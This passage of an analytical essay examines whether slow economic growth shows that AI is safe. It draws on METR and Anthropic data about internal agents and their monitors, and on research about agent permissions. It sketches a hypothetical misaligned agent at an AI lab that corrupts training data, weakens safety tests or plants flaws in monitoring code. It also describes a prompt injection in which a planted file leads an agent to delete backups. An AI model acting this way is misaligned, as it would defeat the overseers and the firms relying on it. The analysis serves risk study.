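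Kokotajlo also considers a more practical objection, that GDP is at least concrete and easy to measure. He would rather measure the right things imprecisely, such as whether smaller failures come first as warnings, or whether progress is spread across many AI projects. He also prefers the value of AI companies to GDP as a proxy. It might give earlier warning, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect and can rise years before those profits arrive. But a secret government project has no share price, and a company's valuation doesn't show whether its agents can change the code for training new models or only suggest changes.

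Kokotajlo makes a good case that growth figures can't be relied on to warn of a loss of control, but his case that the point of no return will probably come before growth speeds up is much weaker. Uncertainty about the two lags makes a long gap more likely in either direction, so it doesn't favor one order over the other. His long list of scenarios is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them need AI that is misaligned, very capable and able to act before anyone stops it. If one of those conditions fails, many of the scenarios fail together. Kokotajlo calls the early point of no return "reasonably likely" but doesn't calculate a probability, and he says the arguments aren't conclusive. Still, people who treat low growth as proof of safety need growth to speed up first nearly every time, and he has shown several plausible ways it might not.

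### AI agents inside AI companies

Another of Kokotajlo's scenarios is closer to what is happening now. In it, AI tools for research might improve so quickly that developers build several more generations before the first one affects economic growth. One of those later generations could then cause a point of no return.

AI companies already use agents to write code, run experiments and help develop new models. GDP may include this research as investment, but it doesn't show whether a person or an agent did the work. The results can also affect the next model without being sold.

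In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on how much of its own research it has handed over to AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls leading, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works without human involvement. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or higher, but Anthropic found no area at level 5.

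The 26 percent is Anthropic's estimate of its own work. The company based it on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. Even a perfect rating would measure delegated authority, not effective access. One agent might lead a whole project inside a sealed test environment, while another might need access to a training cluster for a five-minute job.

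In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company says an automated monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out. That month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 in total. Some of these may have been clumsy mistakes or false alarms, and the block rate doesn't show how many harmful actions got through.

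A separate system reviews what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for more automated checks, and about 50 of the most serious cases go to people. No company could have people read everything that 30,000 agents do, so the arrangement's safety depends heavily on whether the automated systems correctly identify the most serious cases.

People still have a large part in the work, though. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the agents' combined working hours at Anthropic passed those of its human staff in March 2026, but that agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals. This waiting is a safeguard, but it also slows the work, so a company that wants faster research has an obvious reason to let its agents ask less often.

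### Faster research before faster growth

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. It published its findings in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

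The best-known part of the estimate uses Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considers that share very uncertain. It is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the processing power developers use to train models.

The speed-up may be smaller. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate progress on tasks that are harder to check, and the earlier period might have been unusually slow. METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said AI made them up to 12 times as productive. The employees had put little effort into their answers, and one person working faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. If a researcher writes code in an hour instead of a day but then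 waits a week for a training run, the project finishes only a little sooner.

People who looked only at released models would have seen less of the change. The systems behind the acceleration include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Without any internal models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Unreleased models have no customers, so outsiders can't get any warning from their sales.

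In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before automating all of it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. Six months later, research appeared to have sped up substantially without full automation. A company that waits for level 5 before worrying could therefore make the same mistake as someone who waits for GDP to accelerate.

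But humans can keep control while research speeds up. METR found that human researchers still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant, although it saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who points to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and to its view that development could accelerate further by default.

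### How an internal agent could cause a loss of control

A misaligned agent in an ordinary company can damage that company's systems. Inside an AI company, it might also influence the next model. It could alter training data, weaken a safety test or leave a flaw in the code that monitors other agents. The company might then train a successor with the same problem and give it more work because the successor passed the weakened test. Each step could happen before the company released anything.

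This would be a much smaller version of Kokotajlo's neutralized opposition. The agent might only have to give a few researchers a misleading test result, rather than persuade a government that AI was safe. Agents already work on safety research as well as on making models more capable. Anthropic says that in one week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute and about 12 percent of the compute for research that AI carried out.

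The agent would need the ability to do this, a reason to try and a chance to succeed. METR similarly grouped its findings into means, motive and opportunity when it studied whether agents might intentionally cause harm inside AI companies. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review private evidence about how the companies control agents. The companies could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its report.

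Anthropic's figures are mostly evidence of means and opportunity. They show that agents do a great deal of the work and that automated monitors can block their actions on the company's systems. They give little reason to think that the agents have a hidden goal, since a blocked action can come from a mistake as easily as from a plan. An AI company could be approaching what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability" without the misalignment or malfunction that would trigger a loss of control. How close it is depends on which agents can change training code or safety tests without a person's approval, and Anthropic's headline figures don't include that.

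Outsiders can't easily find out. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgment. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies," and concludes that extreme scenarios may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance. Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to its employees', which would help if they can examine permissions as well as productivity.

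AI is speeding up research at AI companies before it has visibly sped up the economy, which is good evidence for Kokotajlo's claim about timing. But these companies are poor evidence about low-value uses of AI, because an agent that helps build a frontier model may be among the most valuable in the world to its owner, even if GDP barely reflects its work yet. A company has strong reasons both to watch such an agent closely and to keep it running.

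## How does access to credentials and infrastructure become leverage?

The owner of an agent that helps build frontier models knows how much depends on it, but an agent in an ordinary company can get wide access without anyone giving it much thought. Somebody issues it a credential with permissions that extend to other systems, where it can take some actions that are hard to undo. The company can limit the damage at each step, but none of these limits is complete.

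### From a credential to lasting damage

Many online services issue credentials as access tokens, strings of characters that a program presents with each request. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes how OAuth, a common standard, lets a person authorize an application to act for them without handing over their password. The token has a scope, which lists what the application may do, and a period of validity. If the storage cleaner's token expires after an hour, a thief who copies it has at most an hour to use it. A token that never expires gives the agent standing access, which continues after the task ends. A short validity period protects less against the agent itself, which can delete many files in an hour.

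The best-known limit on permissions is the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Every program and user should have only the privileges they need to do the job. The storage cleaner, for example, might be allowed to read customer files and move duplicates to a holding folder, but not to touch backups or open accounts.

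Limiting an agent's access to what a job needs is difficult because somebody has to know those needs in advance. An engineer can read a conventional program's code and list the files it opens, but an agent's needs change from one task to the next. An engineer who grants too little access will hear complaints when the agent fails, but granting too much has no visible effect.

Even a permission limited to what a task requires can allow harm. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, gives the example of an agent with permission to read a user's email, which it could use either to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Those links open other accounts, so an agent allowed only to read a mailbox can gain the ability to act in a bank or a cloud service that nobody meant it to enter.

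Access can also spread when one agent hands work to another. Ibrahim and Li describe a coding agent that passes part of a developer's task to a second agent that manages tickets. They argue that authority should narrow at every handoff. For example, an agent that can edit a company's documents might let the next agent edit proposals but not budgets. OAuth handles long chains of handoffs poorly because a token's contents stay fixed once a service has issued it.

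Instructions can also go wrong as they pass along the chain. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of orders that people carry out without thinking critically about them. Current AI systems comply with almost anything that their safety training doesn't block, so a small misunderstanding in the first instruction can pass through several agents without any of them questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request is technically allowed but ambiguous. That would make the agents slower, and their owners would notice the delay every day.

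How much lasting harm an agent causes depends on whether people can undo what it did. Tomašev and colleagues contrast reversible actions, such as drafting an email or flagging a database entry, with irreversible ones, such as sending the email or deleting the database. A company can make some actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days and requiring a second credential, held by a person, to remove them sooner. But this only protects against destruction. If an agent copies customer records to an outside server, the company can do nothing about that copy.

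### The confused deputy

An agent can also do harm with its access without having a hidden goal. The classic case involves a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts the incident, which happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and saved them in a file in its own directory. The staff therefore gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

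Hardy insists that the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the permission. Nobody could have seen this without examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. He blames the problem on the compiler having two sources of authority, its own license and the customer's request, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications needed more than two. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors."

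His preferred solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing its name. Since the customer had no ticket for the billing file, the compiler could not have written debugging output there.

An AI agent is open to the same confusion because it holds its owner's credentials and reads documents, web pages and messages written by others. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in that material and the agent carries them out. For example, a file in the customer folder might say that all backups older than a day are duplicates. The storage cleaner could then delete those backups, even though whoever wrote the file had no access to them.

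The problem is harder to fix in an agent than it was at Tymshare, because the compiler received a file name as a separate piece of data, whereas a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. Capabilities would still help, and Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, recommends them. An agent that has no ticket for the backups can't delete them, whatever it reads. But an agent whose job covers both the customer folder and the backups needs tickets for both, and an attacker could still trick it into using the wrong one.

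### Scoring a permission by its worst effect

A company with hundreds of agents needs some way to decide which permissions deserve attention. Shi and colleagues propose a score for the risk of an action:

R = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, scope)

Confidentiality is how sensitive the information is. Irreversibility is how hard it is to restore the system to its earlier state. It is low for reading a file and high for deleting a log or sending an email. Scope is how far the effects could spread, from a single user's session to an organization or critical infrastructure.

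Taking the maximum gives different priorities from adding the three scores together. The numbers here are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Action | Confidentiality | Irreversibility | Scope | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the only backup | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Reorganize a department's shared files | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Adding the scores ranks the reorganization as slightly riskier than deleting the backup, because the deletion's low scores partly offset its high one. Taking the maximum prevents this offsetting. If losing the backup would ruin the company, it doesn't matter that the backup contained few secrets.

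Taking the maximum also gives an action that scores 1.0 on all three counts the same result as one that scores 1.0 on a single count, although the first is plainly worse. Both methods depend on someone deciding how large a leak must be to be as bad as a given loss of data.

Shi and colleagues deliberately leave likelihood out of the risk score. They compare risk with a separate measure of trust, which reflects where the agent's information came from and how reliable its tools are. The system allows an action if trust is high enough relative to risk, refers it to a person in a middle range, and blocks it below that.

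Shi and colleagues apply their method to the Doubao AI Phone, which had a built-in agent. In December 2025, WeChat and Alipay reportedly froze the accounts of many users who had asked the agent to grab tickets or flash-sale goods for them. The agent had permission to simulate taps on the screen and tapped far faster than a person could, so the apps misidentified the users as bots. A conventional permission check would have allowed this because the permission didn't limit speed. Shi and colleagues give the plan a trust score of 0.18 and a risk of 0.9, a ratio of 0.2, which is below the required 1.2. They chose those scores after the incident, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't test it.

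Shi and colleagues prove that no general method can determine, for every possible agent, whether it is safe to give that agent access. For example, an agent might run an arbitrary computation and delete the whole file system only if the computation finishes. A perfect checker would have to determine whether the computation ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. People can still test a particular agent, but the proof is a reason to rely on limits to access, since an operating system can block a deletion without predicting it. Such limits don't help when the harmful action is one that the agent's job requires.

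### Apollo Research's framework

In the framework they developed at Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues also favor limiting access. They focus on three things outside the AI system that people can change now.

Deployment context includes both where people use an AI system and what job they give it. An AI that transcribes old documents in a military archive and an AI that selects targets are both used in the military, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes when a malfunction could have severe effects and could cascade because of complexity or lack of time. Their examples are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development.

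Affordances are a system's means of acting, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code. To publish on a social media site, a system needs both a connection to the site and permission to publish, though it might be able to read posts with the connection alone. For each affordance, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task requires it and then listing every action it would make possible. They warn that a future system might persuade badly informed users to give it more affordances.

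This list would cover the storage cleaner's administrator rights, but it might not cover the context the agent works in, since a company's file storage is not critical national infrastructure. If the company ran the billing system for a regional hospital network, the same agent would be much closer to a high-stakes context, and the engineer who installed it might not know that.

Stix and colleagues leave capabilities (what a system can do under ideal conditions) and propensities (what it tends to do in actual use) out of their framework. They agree that both matter and would ideally include them, but researchers disagree about which capabilities a loss of control requires, what those capabilities consist of, and how strong they must be. For example, researchers dispute whether an AI would need to be able to copy itself. Companies' thresholds are also hard to compare. In 2025, Anthropic's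 first threshold for AI research was met if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind's was met if AI had substantially accelerated AI development. Agreement on such questions may take a long time, but a government can immediately restrict an agent's access to a power grid.

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has enough capability and access to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. People might create this state by giving a capable system wide permissions under competitive pressure, or the system might create it by exploiting a security flaw to gain access nobody meant it to have. The trigger could be misalignment, but it could also be an ordinary malfunction, like the one that made early GPT models respond to a question about a rare string of characters by defining the word "distribute."

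Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a system will never malfunction. That conclusion depends heavily on the time allowed. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous trigger each year amounts to about 1 percent over ten years, while a 5 percent chance each year amounts to about 40 percent. The number of systems also matters. If a thousand independent systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, the chance of at least one trigger in a single year is about 63 percent. Stix and colleagues give no such probabilities, so we can conclude from their argument that the state is dangerous, but not how soon it would end badly.

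### Control without a password

An AI system can strongly influence a decision without having any credential to carry it out. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a similar split in human organizations between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A chief executive has the formal right to choose a supplier, but will usually accept the head of purchasing's recommendation if no one else has studied the bids.

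Aghion and Tirole find that giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative but reduces their superiors' control. Overload, urgency and lenient rules all affect how much real authority subordinates have, and all three are easy to imagine in an office that uses AI.

Suppose a bank's AI reads loan applications and recommends which to approve. A loan officer makes every decision, but handles 300 applications in an eight-hour day, or 96 seconds each, and reads the AI's summary instead of the full file. If the bank also requires a written explanation for rejecting the AI's advice but not for accepting it, the officer has little reason to disagree. In practice the AI decides who gets a loan, even though it can't move any money and a list of its permissions would make it look harmless.

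A high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove that real authority has moved from the officer to the AI. The officer might agree with 99 percent of the recommendations because 99 percent of them are good. The bank could find out by inserting some deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the officer catches. If the officer catches nearly all of them, the officer still has real authority. The bank could also give officers information that doesn't pass through the AI, since an officer who sees only the AI's summary can't notice what it left out.

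Some companies have gone further and let software direct people, including drivers who physically control the cars. Tomašev and colleagues point out that ride-hailing and logistics firms use algorithms to assign tasks and set performance targets for human workers.

An inventory of credentials won't include this kind of authority, so anyone who judges danger from access alone will miss it. But it is slower to exploit than an administrator password, because a misaligned loan system would have to distort many decisions. Each decision leaves a record that an auditor could compare with the original application.

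### Many copies of one model

A permission that is harmless when one company grants it to an AI model may be riskier when thousands of companies grant it to copies of the same model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated.

Suppose 1,000 firms each use an agent that could do $50,000 of damage, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of doing it in a given year. The total expected damage is $500,000 a year. If the failures are independent, about 10 firms suffer damage in a typical year, and the chance that more than 20 do is below 1 in 500. If all the failures have a single cause, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all 1,000 firms suffer damage at once, for a total of $50 million.

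The expected damage is the same in both cases, so a firm that considers only its own agent has no reason to treat them differently, but the difference matters to everyone else. Ten firms can hire specialists to restore their systems, but a thousand would compete for the same specialists in the same week. If those thousand firms include many of a country's pharmacies or freight companies, their customers can't simply switch to a competitor.

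Many copies of a model could misbehave at once because of a faulty update, a malicious web page that many of them read, or an unintended goal acquired in training. They wouldn't need to communicate or coordinate, since copies of the same model tend to behave similarly in similar circumstances.

Real failures would probably fall between the two extremes. Firms give their agents different instructions, tools and permissions, so a flaw that is disastrous at one firm may have no effect at another. A vendor can release an update to a few customers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki make a conceptual argument and don't estimate how strongly failures would be correlated. Still, no single firm's records would show one model's total access, and the vendor may not know it either, because its customers set the permissions.

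### Two agents compared

A hypothetical firm with $500 million in yearly revenue has two agents built on the same model. Agent A drafts reports and proposals, saves the firm $2 million a year, and can change only drafts. Agent B maintains the firm's computer systems and saves only $40,000 a year, but it has administrator rights over all of them.

The firm takes in about $57,000 an hour, averaged over the year. If agent B shut down the firm's systems for 48 hours, it would put about $2.7 million of revenue at risk. That is more than agent A saves in a year and about 68 times what agent B saves.

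The firm might not lose all of that revenue, because some customers would come back two days later, and it would avoid some costs while it was closed. On the other hand, the figure leaves out the cost of repairs and any lasting loss of customers. It also says nothing about whether agent B would ever shut the systems down. A rough way to include that is:

expected yearly loss = chance of an attempt × chance the agent is capable of it × chance nobody stops it × damage

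Suppose agent B's propensity gives it a 2 percent chance of making an attempt each year, it has a 50 percent chance of being capable of a full shutdown, and monitoring misses one attempt in five. The chance of a full shutdown is then 0.2 percent a year, and the expected annual loss is about $5,500. If a bad draft from agent A could do at most $50,000 of damage, the same probabilities give an expected annual loss of $100. On these assumptions, agent B's expected loss is about 55 times agent A's, although agent B is worth one-fiftieth as much.

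The firm would still be right to use agent B, since the $40,000 in savings far exceeds the $5,500 in expected losses. Using agent B would stop being worthwhile only if the overall chance of a shutdown rose above about 1.5 percent a year. But narrowing its permissions might cost very little and remove most of the risk.

Of the three probabilities, propensity is probably the hardest to estimate. If it were 20 percent instead of 2, agent B's expected loss would exceed its savings. If it were zero, the administrator rights would do no harm except through accidents or attackers. Agent B wouldn't need much capability to switch off a server, because it has administrator rights. It would need more for subtler harm, such as altering the backups for months before anyone needs them.

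Detection can reduce the damage as well as prevent it. If staff notice the shutdown and restore the systems within two hours, the revenue at risk falls from $2.7 million to about $114,000. This assumes they can revoke the agent's access in time.

Multiplying the probabilities also makes them look more independent than they are. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that using the same product of capability, autonomy, access and other factors for every kind of failure would hide important differences between them. A more capable agent may be better at avoiding detection, and a misaligned one might wait until nobody is watching. If monitoring fails in every case where agent B is both willing and able to cause a shutdown, the expected loss rises fivefold to about $27,000.

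Agent A may also do more harm than its permissions suggest. An agent that saves $2 million a year probably produces so many drafts that people may stop reading them carefully. If one draft is a price list with every price 2 percent too low, and the firm uses it for a month, the mistake costs about $830,000 at unchanged sales volumes. Agent A would then have real authority over prices because it does so much work, which is also why it is valuable.

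## Does low economic value mean that AI is only shallowly integrated?

Agent B in the last comparison could shut down a whole firm but saved it only $40,000 a year. People reassured by AI's small economic effect can reply that such agents should be rare. Firms have little reason to give wide access to software that earns them little, and they want to see it work before they trust it with anything important. If most firms behave this way, AI's small effect on output indicates that it doesn't yet have access to much of the economy.

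### The case for shallow integration

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest version of this argument. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay divides the route to a loss of control into two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to the loss of control. They accept that capability will probably grow indefinitely but think people can block the first step, because organizations decide what a system may control and decide slowly where mistakes have serious consequences.

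Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most use decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked variables. None uses transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, since complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they might be used. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, which nobody can know in advance. But hospitals were already using the tool when this failure emerged, so safety concerns hadn't prevented its adoption.

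Self-driving cars are a better example for Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that poorly controlled AI makes no business sense. The cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could only expand testing as fast as safety allowed. Carelessness also hurt companies commercially. Waymo has the best safety record of the four companies that Narayanan and Kapoor compare, while Cruise lost its license and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

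Narayanan and Kapoor expect misaligned systems to fail on lesser tasks too, before anyone trusts them with consequential decisions. But a system could behave well early on because it is waiting for more power. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it an engineering problem and say developers can detect deception by examining a model's internals and using other AI to help. If those methods fail, a good record on small tasks is weak evidence of what the system would do with large ones.

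Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found that many firms behave as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed people responsible for 86 agents in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68 percent said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams used fixed workflows. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. Another investigates software faults and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. Some teams released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were available.

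Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks, and careful teams may have been more willing to talk. Still, their interviews show that reliability limits what some firms let agents do. They also found that 69 percent of deployed agents retrieve confidential data, and that teams put quality ahead of security and relied on restrictions such as read-only access to keep agents secure. An agent can therefore have little control over a firm's systems and still have access to much of the information in them.

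### The exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor allow

Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unique dynamics. They do discuss an agent that controls almost every consumer device, made by a company so large that its going out of business would be little consolation for the damage from an accident. They answer that such concentrated power would be a bigger problem than the accident, and recommend decentralization.

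The consumer-device exception matters more here than the military one, because an agent on consumer devices needn't earn much. A phone maker could include an assistant free with its operating system and give it access to messages, photos and payment apps on most of a country's phones, and the company's AI revenue would not reflect this.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that people have already given AI access to consequential decisions. Its main example is the US armed forces, which the essay had set aside. Its claim that many people let AI answer their emails and messages is more relevant, though the reply gives no figures for it. The reply also argues that competition gives AI companies a reason to tolerate errors. That may be true, but it doesn't show that an ordinary firm would tolerate errors in its payroll.

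### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers direct evidence of how much freedom people give agents. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) from the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. They also studied sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where they could follow a piece of work from start to finish.

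For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't inspect the data by hand, so Claude classified each call from its context. 80 percent of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of calls, and only 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. These figures fit the view that AI is still only shallowly integrated into most organizations.

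The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, the "no human involved" labels were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes counted a human where there was none. For example, it might count a customer whose message the agent was only moderating. The figures could also miss some human involvement, because Anthropic can't see whether its own customers have people review an agent's work later. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests rather than real work.

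In Claude Code, people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

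This looks like the earned trust that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but some of it may come from who the experienced users are. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start.

People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This result fits the argument for calm less well, because involvement should rise with complexity if organizations supervise agents most closely on the hardest work. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. These figures don't show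 that people neglect the most dangerous actions, since complex tasks aren't necessarily the most consequential.

### From a share of calls to actual access

Even a small share of irreversible actions can amount to a large number. In the sample, 0.8 percent is about 8,000 calls. If agents made ten million calls, the same share would be 80,000. If volume then tripled while the irreversible share halved, the number of irreversible actions would rise to 120,000. Use is growing quickly. Later research by Anthropic found that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

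Calls also vary widely in consequence. An email to the wrong customer and the deletion of a firm's only backup each count as one irreversible call. A coding agent might edit files 999 times and then delete a production database, which would make 0.1 percent of its calls irreversible. The researchers sampled calls rather than agents, so agents that make many routine edits count for more in the averages. They also left out types of task that only a few customers performed, which would include unusual uses. Anthropic warns that its averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier."

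Tool-call records show what an agent did but omit most of what it could do, which is their most serious limitation for judging access. The storage cleaner could spend a year moving duplicate files without touching the backups. It would add thousands of reversible calls to the sample and no irreversible ones, even though it had permission to delete everything the whole time.

Unused rights like these are common in ordinary computing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. If agents are similar, a study of tool calls covers a small part of their effective access. Anthropic's result is still good evidence that agents were mostly doing low-risk work in early 2026, but it is weak evidence about what they could have done.

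### What employees say agents can reach

*1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports on an online survey about AI agents' access to company data. 1Password, which makes a password manager, surveyed 1,000 staff at US firms with at least 250 employees between May 26 and June 3, 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half in software development. Seventy-one percent said agents had access to sensitive data such as customer information, intellectual property or HR records. Agents were reaching unapproved data at 41 percent of organizations, and two-fifths of the developers gave agents standing access.

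The survey's best-known finding comes from 1Password's chart of the kinds of data that agents can reach. For each kind, such as HR data or regulated data, about twice as many respondents said agents could reach it in practice as said agents were allowed to. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* describes this as agents touching twice as much data as anyone had signed off on, but the chart doesn't measure volume. A respondent could give the same answer whether an agent had opened one HR file by mistake or copied all of them.

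1Password sells tools for managing the access of people and AI agents, so it benefits if companies find these numbers alarming. Many respondents were also guessing. A third of the IT and security staff said they had no idea how many agents and other automated accounts their company used, so they couldn't know exactly what those agents can access. Their guesses could as easily be too low as too high.

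The 71 percent figure is the more believable one because it is close to the 69 percent that Pan and colleagues found using a different sample, and unlike 1Password, they don't sell access software. Pan and colleagues counted individual agents, while 1Password asked staff about their companies. Together, the results make it hard to argue that agents don't access important information. The claim about unapproved data depends much more on 1Password alone.

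This is consistent with Anthropic's figures. An agent can read customer records all day, with a person nearby, without doing anything irreversible, but that access is enough for it to leak them.

### Does value set the scope of permissions?

Atwell writes that an agent's value is tightly correlated with what it is allowed to access, but she gives no data for this. The claim also doesn't support the step from low value to little access, which the argument for calm depends on. A valuable agent may need wide access to do its job, but an agent with wide access can still produce little value.

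A simple model shows what value does affect. Suppose an agent is worth V dollars a year to a firm. Narrowing its permissions to what the job needs would cost S in engineers' time, and the firm expects broad permissions to cost it L in accidents. If narrow permissions prevent those accidents and the agent works equally well either way, the firm's net gain is:

- V − L with broad access
- V − S with narrow access
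- 0 without the agent

The firm prefers broad access to narrow whenever L is smaller than S. The agent's value appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels out, so it only affects whether the firm uses the agent at all. With S at $5,000, the best choices are:

| Value of the agent | Firm expects to lose $500 | Firm expects to lose $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Broad access | No agent |
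| $2 million | Broad access | Narrow access |

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the case in the right-hand column, where a firm that sees the danger turns down the less valuable agent and restricts the more valuable one. They recognize that companies will always be tempted to let AI do larger tasks from end to end, but expect the added danger to restrain them: "These risks will act as a natural check against ceding too much control." This check requires the firm to notice the risks. If the true expected loss is $20,000 but the firm believes it is $500, it gives both agents broad access.

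A low-value agent may be more likely to fall in the left-hand column. Managers and lawyers tend to examine a $2 million project, while an engineer may set up a $3,000 one alone in an afternoon. The person paying for a tool that saves $3,000 also sees no sense in spending $5,000 to restrict it. Low value can therefore lead to broader access, as it did with the storage cleaner.

The cost of narrowing access matters as much as the expected loss. If narrowing cost $300 instead of $5,000, even the firm that expects to lose only $500 would choose narrow access for both agents. Atwell quotes Jason Meller of 1Password, who argues that people won't use the secure option unless it becomes the easy one. His company has a commercial interest in selling that option, but the calculation here supports his argument.

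### Defaults and convenience

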